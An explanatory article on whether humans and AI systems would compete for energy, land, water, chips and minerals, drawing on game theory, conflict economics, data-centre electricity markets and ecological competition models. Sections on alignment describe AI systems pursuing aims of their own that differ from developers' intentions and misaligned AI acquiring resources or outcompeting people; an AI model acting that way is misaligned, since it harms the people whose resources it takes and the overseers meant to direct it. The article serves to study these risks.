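# Would AI systems and humans compete for resources?

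## What would it mean for humans and AI systems to compete?

Humans and artificial intelligence (AI) systems would compete for resources if both needed the same scarce things, such as energy, land and computing hardware. Researchers in AI safety and economics study who would get these resources, on what terms, and whether the losing side would still have enough. AI runs on chips housed in data centres, which need electricity, cooling, metals and land. People also need energy and materials, as well as land, above all to grow food.

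Biologists have long studied populations that live off the same supply, and economists and game theorists model rivalry among people, firms and states. Writers on AI borrow from all of these fields. The borrowed models fit AI only as well as their assumptions do, and biologists made several of theirs for organisms that eat, breed and die.

### Interests and rival resources

An agent's interests are whatever its behaviour reliably promotes. A chess program has an interest in winning and a vine has an interest in sunlight, whether or not either feels anything. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) builds a mathematical model of bargaining between a human population and an AI population, and infers the preferences of both from their behaviour. The argument therefore requires only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals. This is useful for studying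 competition because a farmer who loses a field to a data centre loses it whether or not the machines inside have experiences. However, past behaviour is an imperfect guide to behaviour in new circumstances, so any statement about a machine's interests is partly a guess.

A resource is rival if one user's consumption leaves less for others. Land and electricity are rival, whereas any number of people can use a mathematical proof at once. AI involves both kinds of resource. The software can be copied at almost no cost, but compute, the chips and machine time that AI systems run on, is rival. Two firms can run the same program, but neither can use the machine time that the other is using.

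### Competition and conflict

Two agents compete when both would benefit from the same rival resource and there isn't enough of it for both. Conflict is narrower because it requires one side to harm the other to get or keep the resource. Two bakers bidding for the same shop are competing, and they are in conflict if one smashes the other's ovens to get it.

Ecologists make nearly the same distinction but call both kinds competition. *Experimental Evolution of Interference Competition* gives the standard terms. In exploitative competition, organisms affect each other only by using up a common resource. In interference competition, they harm each other directly, for instance with toxins or aggression, which benefits an organism only when it gains more from removing a competitor than it loses by producing and using the weapon. *Resource competition and technological diversity* applies these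 terms to firms and suggests that which kind occurs often depends on the resource. Users can share a divisible resource by drawing on it at different times or places, whereas an indivisible one tends to produce a direct fight. By that reasoning, electricity should cause fewer fights than the only good site for a dam.

Economists began studying conflict rather late. Hirshleifer, in *The Dark Side of the Force*, complains that the main tradition of economics covers only one way of making a living, producing useful things, and leaves out the other, appropriating what someone else has produced. Conflict in this sense includes lawsuits, strikes and takeover contests as well as war, so it need not involve violence.

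An AI that can outbid people for land, energy and materials can also harm them without any war, as Mohseni points out, because it reduces what they have left. Evidence that machines would not attack people therefore doesn't settle whether people would end up with less.

### Three payoff tables

Game theory studies choices in which the best option for each party depends on what the others choose. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) illustrates the range of possible relationships between parties with an example in which Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty are travelling on separate trains. They cannot communicate, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station or stay on. Schelling gives three versions of the example that differ only in the rewards. The tables below add illustrative numbers to each version, with Holmes's payoff first in each cell.

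Suppose that both men win a prize if they get off at the same station, whichever it is. This is a game of pure common interest:

| | Moriarty: next station | Moriarty: later station |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes: next station** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Holmes: later station** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose that Holmes wins if they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins if they get off at the same one. This game is zero-sum, meaning that the payoffs in every cell add up to zero and any gain to one side is an equal loss to the other.

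| | Moriarty: next station | Moriarty: later station |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes: next station** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Holmes: later station** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

In the last version both men gain by meeting, but Holmes gains more at the next station and Moriarty gains more at the later one. Their interests partly agree and partly clash, which makes the game mixed-motive:

| | Moriarty: next station | Moriarty: later station |
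|---|---|---|
| **Holmes: next station** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Holmes: later station** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Holmes and Moriarty would use a telephone differently in each of the three games. If they had a common interest, Holmes would announce his station. In the zero-sum game he would keep quiet, because anything true he revealed could only help Moriarty. In the mixed-motive game they would talk and bargain. Schelling placed strikes, negotiations and most wars in this last class. He considered pure conflict a special case that would arise in a war of complete extermination, "otherwise not even in war".

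Pure conflict, where any outcome better for one player is worse for the other, is rare among the simplest games. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) considers games with two players who each have two options. If one records only how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is rarer still with a third player, since two of the three can usually gain by working together, if only against the third. This is a count of possible games, not of how often people and machines will meet each one. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues say they believe pure conflict is also rare in the real world, but they don't measure this. Their count is still a useful corrective for anyone who knows AI mainly through chess, Go and poker. Researchers favoured such games partly because two-player zero-sum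 games are unusually easy to solve.

### Why a fixed supply does not settle the matter

When two users divide ten units of electricity, each always benefits from more, and nothing else is at stake, the division is a pure contest because any unit one gets is lost to the other. But this doesn't imply that their whole relationship is a pure contest.

Two users of the same resources may value them differently. Suppose they share ten units of electricity and ten of land. The first user gets a value of 3 from each unit of electricity and 1 from each unit of land, and the second gets the reverse. If they split everything equally, each has a total value of 20. If the first takes all the electricity and the second all the land, each has 30, even though neither supply has grown. In a footnote, Schelling gives the general rule that two pure-conflict games played at the same time leave room for negotiation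 unless the rate at which one side's loss becomes the other's gain is identical in both. The rates differ here because a unit of electricity is worth three times as much to the first user as to the second, and the reverse is true of land.

The users can also produce more. If two of the ten units go into building a generator that yields six, there are fourteen to divide. This works better for electricity than for land, and a larger supply does not always reduce competition. *A shift from exploitation to interference competition with increasing density* collects plant studies with conflicting results. In one perennial grass, competition above ground eased as light increased, but in a common weed, competition was most intense when light and nitrogen were both at their highest.

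Fighting also wastes resources. Suppose a fight over the ten units destroys four of them, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining six. Each side can expect 3 units from fighting but would get 5 from an equal split, so both gain by settling. If one side is stronger and wins nine times in ten, it can expect 5.4 units from fighting and will refuse an equal split. It would still accept seven units, and the weaker side would be better off taking the other three than fighting for an expected 0.6.

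If both sides want to avoid a fight, they can make a deal, though it may heavily favor one of them. If the stronger side could seize everything without losing anything, the two sides would no longer share an interest in avoiding a fight. Much of the disagreement about powerful AI is over whether one side could ever do this.

### Why the question is about interests and not species

The tables deliberately leave open what kind of creature each player is, which goes against the common picture of humanity on one side and machines on the other. Economists already treat people as strangers with their own aims, and still predict that they will trade. A baker wants money and a customer wants bread, and they trade because they want different things. Unfamiliar aims alone do not make a machine worse placed to trade than the baker.

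However, according to Garfinkel and Skaperdas in *Economics of Conflict*, the traditional models that predict trade assume that property rights are perfectly and costlessly enforced. Without that assumption, people can take goods as well as produce or buy them. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* goes further and derives conflict directly from self-interest. When defending property is costly, prices depend on relative power as well as on tastes and technology, and enforcement costs can prevent exchange altogether. Economics therefore shows that humans and AI systems could trade peacefully if something stopped each side from taking what the other has, but not that they would.

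In biology, too, a difference in species is a poor guide to whether two organisms will compete. *A shift from exploitation to interference competition with increasing density* notes that competition within a species is often stronger than competition between species. This is because members of the same species need the same resources, as when two seedlings of the same grass need the same light and nitrogen. Bees and flowering plants are very different, yet the plants feed the bees and the bees pollinate the plants. The differences between machines and people therefore tell us little about whether they would compete. They may mean that the two need different things, but they may also mean that neither cares what happens to the other.

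### AI as a tool and AI with aims of its own

Competition between humans and AI systems can mean two different things. People who own AI systems can use them as tools to compete with other people, or AI systems can acquire resources for their own aims. A person priced out of electricity might not notice the difference, but the remedies differ because owners are subject to laws and taxes in ways that an AI system with its own aims might not be.

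What separates the two situations is alignment, the degree to which an AI system's aims include what people want. Mohseni expresses it as a number α between 0 and 1:

AI's payoff = (1 − α) × output of its own goal + α × human payoff

At α = 0 the system gives people resources only in exchange for something it needs from them, and at α = 1 its only goals are theirs. In the simplest case, each unit of a resource is worth 1 to whichever side holds it. Giving people one unit then changes the AI's payoff by 2α − 1, which is a loss when α is below one half and a gain when it is above. The exact threshold has little significance because, as Mohseni warns, such numbers are meaningful only relative to the units used to measure the two payoffs. A system is misaligned if its aims conflict with what people want.

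When alignment succeeds, person and machine have a pure common interest, as Dafoe and colleagues put it, but a system perfectly aligned with its owner still competes with the owner's rivals. In Mohseni's model, if AI remains a tool, the second bargaining party is whoever controls it, and α measures how much those people care about everyone else. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) similarly predicts that if AI agents are even moderately aligned with their owners, the result should be a mix of cooperation and competition like that in human societies, though delegation to machines may make conflicts arise faster and on a larger scale.

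*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the tool case as a principal–agent problem, the economist's term for the difficulty of getting someone to act on your behalf. The paper argues that as systems become more autonomous, this gives way to a non-cooperative game, which it calls structurally unstable. A non-cooperative game is one in which no outside authority enforces agreements, so the players need not be hostile. All three of the Holmes and Moriarty tables qualify, including the one in which the two men want exactly the same thing. Autonomy is also separate from aims. An assistant that answers hundreds of emails unsupervised is highly autonomous, but it remains a tool as long as it serves the person whose emails they are.

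Today's AI systems mostly fit the tool description. Companies own the chips, pay for the power and decide which models to run, so when a data centre outbids a factory for electricity, the competition is between two firms. But Mohseni cites several studies as evidence that AI systems already act as if they pursue goals, and that these can differ from the goals their developers intended. This is far from holding land and power stations for their own purposes, but it suggests that AI systems may not always behave like tools, even though companies own them.

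In either situation, how much the parties compete and who comes off worse depend on three things: whether they need the same resources, whether either needs the other, and what each can take or withhold. A data centre and a wheat field can both use the same flat land, but AI systems don't need the wheat. An AI that relies on people to make its chips and run its power grid loses something if those people go hungry. Mohseni traces human leverage over AI to two sources, supplying something the AI depends on and being able to make it worse off, and either can shrink while the other holds. The same factors apply between the owners of AI and everyone else. A firm that still needs workers has a reason to pay them, and a government that can tax the firm's data centres or cut off their power can bargain with it even if it needs no workers.

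## Which resources do both need, and who competes for them now?

People and AI systems both depend on energy, land, water, chips and minerals. Today, technology companies compete for these resources with other human buyers, such as households, farmers and factories. So we can learn from this competition which supplies are tight, but not how an AI with its own aims would behave.

### How much energy each side uses

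People need energy from food, and they use fuel and electricity to heat their homes, travel and make things. AI systems run on electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. This includes data centres that stream films and store email, so AI's own use is smaller.

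This can be compared with food by converting both to average power. A diet of about 2,000 kilocalories a day supplies roughly 100 watts.

Data centres: 485 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 55 gigawatts (GW)

Food: 8.2 billion people × 100 watts ≈ 820 GW, or about 0.8 terawatts (TW)

People therefore eat about fifteen times as much energy as data centres use. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 108 GW, which would roughly halve the ratio. If data centres' use kept doubling every five years, it would match today's food energy in about twenty years. This is only an extrapolation, and even for 2030 the highest published forecast is nearly seven times the lowest (Van de Graaf, 2025, *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*).

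AI systems need electricity rather than food, so they compete directly with other users of electricity. The IEA puts data centres at 1.5% of world electricity demand in 2025, which implies total world demand of about 3.7 TW. Most of the rest goes to homes, offices and factories. But data centres' share can be much larger locally, and in Ireland it is already more than a fifth, according to Van de Graaf.

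*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), a largely speculative essay, compares a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, with a modern AI chip that draws over 1,000. This comparison leaves out the power needed by the body that keeps the brain alive. Even counting the whole body, one such chip uses as much power as ten people get from food.

More efficient chips and software are quickly reducing the energy each AI task uses, but they don't limit AI's total demand for electricity. The IEA reports that energy use per task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If AI answered every conventional internet search with a short text, it would use less than 4 TWh a year. Yet data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those built for AI used 50% more. People are using AI more often, and for tasks such as making videos or running agents, which can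 take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short answer. Van de Graaf mentions the Jevons paradox, the possibility that making something more efficient increases total consumption because people use so much more of it.

Electricity supply can grow too. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects US solar capacity to rise from 182 GW in 2026 to 223 GW in 2027. Solar panels produce about a quarter of their rated power on average, so the extra 41 GW would supply an average of about 10 GW. The EIA expects US power demand to rise by 130 TWh over the same year, or about 15 GW on average, as Disavino (2026) reports in *US Power Use To Beat Record Highs In 2026 And 2027*. The new panels could cover about two thirds of that increase over the year, but they would need storage to supply power at night.

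### Why food needs more land than solar power

People can do much less to increase the supply of land. They use it for homes, roads and forestry, but above all for farming, which occupies about 4.8 billion hectares, or a little under 0.6 hectares per person. AI systems need land for buildings and, if they run on solar power, much more for panels.

The table gives rough figures for what a hectare yields in each use, averaged over day and night and over the whole year.

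| One hectare of | Average yield | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| All farmland, including pasture | 0.17 kW of food | fewer than 2 people |
| Wheat, at 3.5 tonnes a year | 1.6 kW of food | about 15 people |
| Solar panels in a sunny region | 100 kW of electricity | about 100 chips using 1 kW each |

The first row is the 0.82 TW that people eat divided by the total area of farmland. It slightly underestimates what farms produce, because some land grows cotton or fuel crops and people waste a lot of food. The wheat figure is based on a yield close to the world average and an energy content of about 14 megajoules per kilogram.

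Sunlight delivers roughly 2,000 kW to a hectare in a sunny region, averaged over the year. A solar panel turns about a fifth of the light that hits it into electricity, but the gaps between rows lower the whole site's yield to around 5%. Wheat stores less than a thousandth of the year's sunlight in its grain. It grows for only part of the year, misses most of the light that reaches it, burns much of the sugar it makes to stay alive, and puts much of the rest into straw and roots that people can't eat. Livestock lower the yield further because they use most of the energy in their feed to move and keep warm, though much pasture is too dry or steep for crops.

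At these yields, running every data centre in 2025 on solar power would have taken about 550,000 hectares, or roughly 0.01% of the world's farmland. Even if AI used as much energy as all the food people eat contains, the panels would cover less than 0.2% of that farmland, plus some extra to cover storage losses. The data centre buildings need less land than the panels. Van de Graaf describes a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi that spans ten square miles, while the panels to power it would cover nearly 200. He concludes that land is rarely the limiting factor when companies choose a site. Many panels can also go on roofs or in deserts, where they don't displace crops.

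A farmer could earn far more from solar panels than from wheat. If wheat sells for $200 a tonne and solar power for $30 a megawatt-hour, a hectare brings in $700 a year with wheat and about $26,000 with panels. Panels cost much more than seed, so the gap in profit is smaller than the gap in revenue, but a solar developer could still outbid a wheat farmer for many sunny fields near a power line. Developers displace little farming today, largely because they need so little land. If they came to need much more, people who own no land would have the most to lose.

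### Water, chips and minerals

Farmers use most of the fresh water that people take from rivers and aquifers, and households and factories use much of the rest. Data centres evaporate water to carry away heat, and Van de Graaf says this cooling takes millions of gallons a day. One million gallons a day is about 1.4 million cubic metres a year, enough to cover 140 hectares of crops to a depth of a metre. That is as much water as one large farm uses, and few people in a wet region would notice the difference.

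Water is expensive to move, so a plentiful supply elsewhere is little help to a dry town. Two thirds of the data centres built in the United States since 2022 are in regions that are short of water, according to Van de Graaf, who also mentions disputes over scarce supplies in Arizona, Spain and Singapore. Operators can often save water by using other cooling methods, though these tend to need more electricity. Most of AI's water use happens at the power plants that supply the data centres, so replacing gas or coal plants with solar panels would save water as well as fuel.

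AI needs chips more than any other resource, while people need them only as parts of other things, such as phones, cars and hospital equipment. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips at its factories in Taiwan. New chip factories take years to build, so supply rises slowly even when prices go up.

The current bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI processors quickly enough to keep them busy. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers make this memory on the same kind of silicon wafers as the ordinary memory in phones and laptops, so making more of it leaves fewer wafers and less factory space for ordinary memory. Laptop buyers then face higher prices, and may never learn that demand from AI is a cause.

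Data centres also contain a lot of metal. Van de Graaf cites IEA projections that by 2030 they will need more than half a million tonnes of copper and 75,000 tonnes of silicon a year. Their share of world demand could reach 2% for each. For gallium, which manufacturers use in some power electronics, it could be more than a tenth. Everyone else needs copper too, for wiring and motors. New mines often take over a decade to open, but recyclers can recover the copper from an old data centre, unlike the electricity it used.

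Governments are the main rivals for several of these materials. China refines 80 to 90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths, and it restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023. Because of this kind of control, buyers can face a shortage even when there is plenty in the ground.

### Paying for spare capacity

The clearest contest over electricity is in the eastern United States, where a company called PJM runs the grid for 67 million people. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. Customers pay for this in addition to the electricity they use.

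The price of this promise has risen enormously. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives the prices, in dollars per megawatt per day, for delivery years that begin in June:

| Delivery year | Price |
|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 |

Temporary caps held down the last three prices. Without the cap, the latest price would have been $554.72 in PJM's simulation, Phillips (2026) reports in a newsletter post, *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*.

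Despite the elevenfold increase, the July 2026 auction secured only 525 megawatts of new and upgraded generation. It left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability standard, which allows for a shortfall in supply about once in ten years (PJM, 2026). PJM will therefore have smaller reserves and a greater risk of outages, though outages aren't certain.

Developers have trouble responding to the price. PJM (2025) said that over 46,000 megawatts of approved projects remained unbuilt, and blamed permits, supply chains and changing costs for many of the delays. The State of New Jersey adds that investors are wary because they don't know how much electricity data centres will need or how PJM will change its rules. A power plant can last for decades, and investors don't want to build one for demand that may not appear.

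PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the July capacity auction, or 38%, to data centres, as Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*. Over four auctions, it estimates their share at $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion. PJM notes that the $16.4 billion is not the total bill to customers, because many suppliers have their own plants or long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price.

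PJM also buys capacity to meet forecast demand, including demand from data centres that companies haven't finished building. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* that in November 2026 the monitor and several state consumer advocates asked PJM to delay its December auction until it took data centres out of the forecast. Households can therefore pay for a data centre's electricity demand before that demand exists, and even if it never does. They can also pay for demand from data centres in other states. Phillips recounts a complaint from Maryland's consumer advocate that hardly any of the data centres behind the costs were in Maryland.

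Capacity is only part of the cost of electricity. Utility Dive (2026), a trade publication, reports that wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54% in a year. Its breakdown implies that capacity accounted for about a third of the increase and the energy itself for more than half. Natural gas also became more expensive that year, which would have raised energy costs with or without data centres. But data centres can also raise energy costs by making the grid use more expensive plants, so capacity auction prices alone don't measure their total effect.

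### Have data centres raised household bills?

US households paid an average of 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity in 2024 and 17.3 cents in 2025, and the EIA expects 18.2 cents in 2026. General inflation accounts for some of the increase, so data centres are not responsible for all of it. Utility Dive, citing research by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reports that the average US electricity price in 2025 was only 3% higher than in 2019 after inflation.

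More demand can lower the average price of electricity. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year for power plants and lines, and sells a billion kilowatt-hours that each need 4 cents of fuel. It must charge 14 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover its costs. A data centre then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours, which raises the average fuel cost to 4.5 cents. If the grid has enough spare capacity, the price falls to 12.5 cents because the fixed costs are spread over more kilowatt-hours. If the grid needs another $50 million a year of plants and lines, the price rises to 16.5 cents.

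The best causal evidence for the years up to 2024 fits the first case. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) found that 10% more data-centre capacity in a state lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4%. They estimate that data-centre growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered the average household's price by around 6%.

A simple comparison between states wouldn't have shown this, because companies may choose to build where they expect electricity to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore looked for something that influences where data centres are built but has no other link to electricity prices. They used the length of the highways that the federal government planned for each state in 1947, and adjusted for population and economic output. But highways also attract warehouses and factories, which could affect electricity prices too. The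 statistical link between the highway plan and data centres is also fairly weak, although their main test allows for this. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from power companies.

Other studies mostly agree with them about the past. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) finds that prices have tended to fall in states where demand grew, and that having many data centres doesn't seem to change this. But *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, describes a Georgia Tech working paper which found that prices rose slightly on average in a subset of US counties after their first data centre arrived.

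This is consistent with what is happening in PJM. The data that Watten and colleagues used end in 2024, and customers started paying the much higher capacity prices in June 2025. They warn that supply shortages could reverse their result, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group cite PJM as a sign that the past may be a poor guide to the future. Data centres probably helped keep prices down while spare capacity was plentiful, and are now pushing them up where it has run out.

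### Who builds the new supply, and who pays

In Texas, the effect of new data centres on other electricity users depends heavily on what gets built and where. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if companies built all 371 data centres announced there, which would need a total of 38.9 GW by 2030. Without new power plants or lines, the shortfall would be about a tenth of the electricity supplied. With them, households would pay an extra 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in summer, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two thirds of the increase would come from higher wholesale prices, and the rest from charges for new power lines.

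The increase falls to 0.92 cents if developers can build gas plants next to the data centres, because the electricity no longer has to travel over congested lines. It rises to 1.87 cents if data centres don't help pay for the shared lines. These figures are modelled, and they rest on the generous assumption that companies will build everything they have announced. With three quarters of the announced demand, the wholesale part of the increase is about a third smaller.

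Technology companies can also help to pay for new supply. They are the largest corporate buyers of renewable power on long-term contracts, according to the IEA (2025). These contracts guarantee a developer's income, which makes it easier to borrow money for a wind or solar farm. They add to the supply that data centres draw on only if the farm wouldn't have been built otherwise; if it would have been, the company is buying power that other customers could have used.

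Governments sometimes require data centres to bring their own power. Van de Graaf notes that Ireland's grid operator froze new projects in 2022, except for those that could generate their own electricity. Singapore stopped approving data centres in 2019 and later allowed some under strict efficiency rules. In the United States, many developers are planning on-site gas plants because a grid connection takes too long. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power could be running data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

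A data centre with its own gas plant puts less pressure on the grid, but it still competes for turbines with the power companies that supply everyone else. It must also build 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it needs, because it has no backup from the grid when a turbine breaks down. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025 and manufacturers are struggling to keep up, so a company that builds its own plant to avoid waiting for a grid connection may have to wait for turbines instead.

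## When can two populations that use the same resource coexist?

Biologists usually approach this question with a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out separately in the 1920s. Several writers on AI have borrowed the equations, or at least the conclusions biologists draw from them.

### The Lotka–Volterra equations

A small population with plenty of food grows at a steady rate per head, r. Growth slows as the population fills its environment, and stops at the carrying capacity K, which is the population that the environment can sustain indefinitely. If N is the size of the population:

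growth of N = r × N × (1 − N/K)

If the capacity is 100, the growth rate per head is 90% of its maximum at a population of 10, 50% at a population of 50, and zero at a population of 100.

Lotka and Volterra's equations add a second population that uses some of the same resources:

growth of N₁ = r₁ × N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + α₁₂ × N₂)/K₁)

growth of N₂ = r₂ × N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + α₂₁ × N₁)/K₂)

The new term, α, is the competition coefficient. It compares the effect of one member of the other population with that of one more member of the same population. If α₁₂ is 0.5, two members of the second population slow the first population's growth as much as one extra member of the first would. A coefficient of 0 means the other population has no effect, and one above 1 means its members do more harm than the population's own, perhaps because they release a poison. The two coefficients can differ. For example,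 a tree shades the grass far more than the grass hinders the tree.

Ecologists usually connect the coefficients to niche overlap, the degree to which two populations depend on the same resources. *Species competition* (Hernández-García, López and colleagues, 2009) places each species at a point in an abstract space, such as a line from small prey to large prey, and assumes that species close together compete more. It also mentions rival technologies in a market as an example of this kind of competition.

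### Who can grow from a small start

To see whether two populations can coexist, suppose that the second has filled the environment and a few members of the first arrive. The second population is then at K₂ and the first is close to zero, so the first equation becomes:

growth per head of the newcomers = r₁ × (1 − α₁₂ × K₂/K₁)

This is positive if α₁₂ is less than K₁/K₂. Swapping the roles shows that the second population can grow from a small start if α₂₁ is less than K₂/K₁. Balciunas (2007), in *The logistic equation and a critique of the theory of natural selection*, gives the same pair of conditions for coexistence. There are four possible outcomes:

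| Can the first grow when rare? | Can the second grow when rare? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both persist |
| Yes | No | The first eliminates the second |
| No | Yes | The second eliminates the first |
| No | No | Whichever has a big enough head start wins |

When the capacities are equal, both populations persist if both coefficients are below 1. Each population then limits its own growth more than it limits the other's, so if one becomes very common, the rare one can recover.

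The last row shows the reverse case, with capacities of 100 and coefficients of 1.5. A full population of either kind limits newcomers of the other kind as much as 150 of their own would, which is more than their capacity of 100. The established population therefore keeps the other out, even though the two are equally matched.

The growth rates r₁ and r₂ don't appear in either condition. In these equations, breeding faster brings a population to its final size sooner, but it can't make a small population grow where it would otherwise shrink. Machines would therefore get no lasting advantage here just from the speed at which software can copy itself, which people often point to, though that speed could decide which side gets the head start in the last row.

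### When one population keeps finding more to use

Suppose both carrying capacities are 100 and both coefficients are 0.5. The populations stop changing when N₁ + 0.5 × N₂ = 100 and N₂ + 0.5 × N₁ = 100, which gives about 67 of each. Together they number about 133, more than either could reach alone, because they only partly depend on the same things.

Now raise the second population's capacity and leave everything else as it was:

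| Second population's capacity | First settles at | Second settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 67 |
| 150 | 33 | 133 |
| 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 300 | 0 | 300 |

At a capacity of 300, the second population exerts a pressure of 150 on the first, which can bear only 100, so the first dies out. This happens only because there are more of the second population. The overlap is the same as before, no individual takes more from the other side than it used to, and the two populations don't fight.

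If machines were the second population, people could lose out just because machines kept finding ways to use more energy and land, even if the machines never became hostile or needed anything new. Hernández-García and colleagues prove something similar for many species. The pattern of overlap determines whether coexistence is stable, but only if the capacities leave room for every species.

However, the example assumes that each additional machine competes with people as strongly as the earlier ones did. Suppose instead that the extra 200 units of capacity come from deserts that the first population can't use. A full second population of 300 then exerts the same total pressure as 100 did before, so the average coefficient falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. The first population settles at about 55 instead of zero. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether machines expand into resources that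 people use.

### Gause's experiments

The Soviet biologist Georgii Gause tested these ideas in the early 1930s and described the results in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He used *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that eats bacteria and is just large enough to count under a microscope. He grew two species, *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum*, in small glass tubes, fed them fresh bacteria every day, and counted the animals in samples.

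In separate tubes, each species multiplied quickly and then levelled off, much as the single-population equation predicts. In a shared tube, both grew at first, but then *P. caudatum* dwindled away over a few weeks and *P. aurelia* took over.

Gause also paired *P. caudatum* with a third species, *P. bursaria*, in tubes that contained both bacteria and yeast. A small difference in diet and location let both species survive. *P. caudatum* fed mainly on bacteria floating in the upper part of the tube, while *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast that had sunk to the bottom.

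The first pair is still a popular test case, though not everyone describes it the same way. Gilman, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Leslie Population Models in Predator-Prey and Competitive Populations*, fit a model with age groups to the two species and classify the case as competitive coexistence. Exclusion takes time, so a short record can end while the losing species is still alive.

### Why one species should win

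Biologists generalised results like Gause's into the principle of competitive exclusion. Under the version in *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (Wang and Liu, 2019), two species that compete for one limiting resource cannot coexist at constant population densities. More generally, the number of species that coexist steadily cannot exceed the number of resources they live on.

Each species has a break-even level of the resource, at which births just replace deaths. Suppose one species breaks even at five units of food in the water and another at eight. The first keeps growing until it has eaten the food down to five units, which is too little for the second to replace its deaths. The food can't stay at both five and eight units, so only one species can hold steady.

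Even a small difference between two species can prevent them from coexisting. In one of Wang and Liu's simulations, both species feed equally well, but one has a death rate of 0.0005 and the other 0.0006, and the second dies out.

### How competitors avoid exclusion

There would be far fewer species if exclusion applied to every two populations that use the same resource. Dozens of kinds of plankton live in the same water on a handful of nutrients, which ecologists call the paradox of the plankton. Wang and Liu mention that a gram of rainforest soil holds 2,000 to 18,000 distinct microbial genomes. The proof of exclusion is sound, so real populations must violate its assumptions, and they do so in several ways.

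Two populations that share a resource may depend on different things, and the shared resource doesn't limit them if neither runs short of it. People and AI systems both use electricity, but people would starve without farmland long before they missed the electricity that data centres use. A single resource can also act as several. Girel and Richard (2026), in *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource*, show that two populations can coexist stably if they prefer different ages of the same resource, such as young and adult prey. Similarly, electricity at midday and electricity on a winter evening might be separate resources if data centres could pause their work when households needed power most.

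Hernández-García and colleagues find that how much competitors must differ to coexist depends on how competition fades with distance between their niches. If competition is strong out to a certain distance and then drops sharply, the surviving species end up about 1.4 times that distance apart. If it fades more gradually, very similar species can coexist.

Two populations that use the same resource can also coexist by living in different places. In *The Limits to AIs*, a blog post written with the AI model Claude, the chemist Ugo Bardi compares people and AI to grass and trees, which both need sunlight. Trees usually win by shading the grass, but they can't grow above a certain altitude, so grass grows there without competition from them. Bardi suggests that solar-powered AI would prefer deserts and eventually space, and would leave people the cloudier regions, where solar panels work less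 well.

The comparison is weak because trees can't survive above the treeline, whereas solar panels also work in cloudy regions. Even there, a hectare of panels yields many times more energy than a hectare of wheat. Machines would have a reason to start with the deserts, but they would stay within them only as long as they had better options than expanding into cloudy regions. Bardi accepts that panels could still cover those regions, and relies on the move to space to prevent it.

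Changing conditions can also let competitors coexist. Stevenson (2022), in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, simulated two species that gather food on a 50-by-50 grid and differ only in how readily they reproduce. In constant conditions, ten fast breeders introduced among 100 slow ones always took over. It took them 654 generations on average when they were eight times as likely to reproduce at each opportunity, and 1,223 when they were about five times as likely. When Stevenson added summers and winters, both species could persist, but only in narrow ranges of conditions. Slow breeders stored enough food to get through the winter, and fast breeders recovered quickly in the spring.

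In one kind of winter, the fastest breeders died out in all 110 runs where they had the grid to themselves, because they had crowded it in summer and saved too little food.

In Wang and Liu's model, two predator species can also live steadily on one kind of prey, because two predators of the same species can chase the same animal. A predator's success then depends on how many others are hunting as well as on how much prey there is, which breaks an assumption of the proof.

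Exclusion therefore describes where two populations end up if conditions stay the same for long enough. Ten human generations, at 25 to 30 years each, take 250 to 300 years, and technology and law would change many times in that period. People might never be excluded as the equations predict, but they could still lose a great deal on the way toward that outcome.

### Contests between individuals

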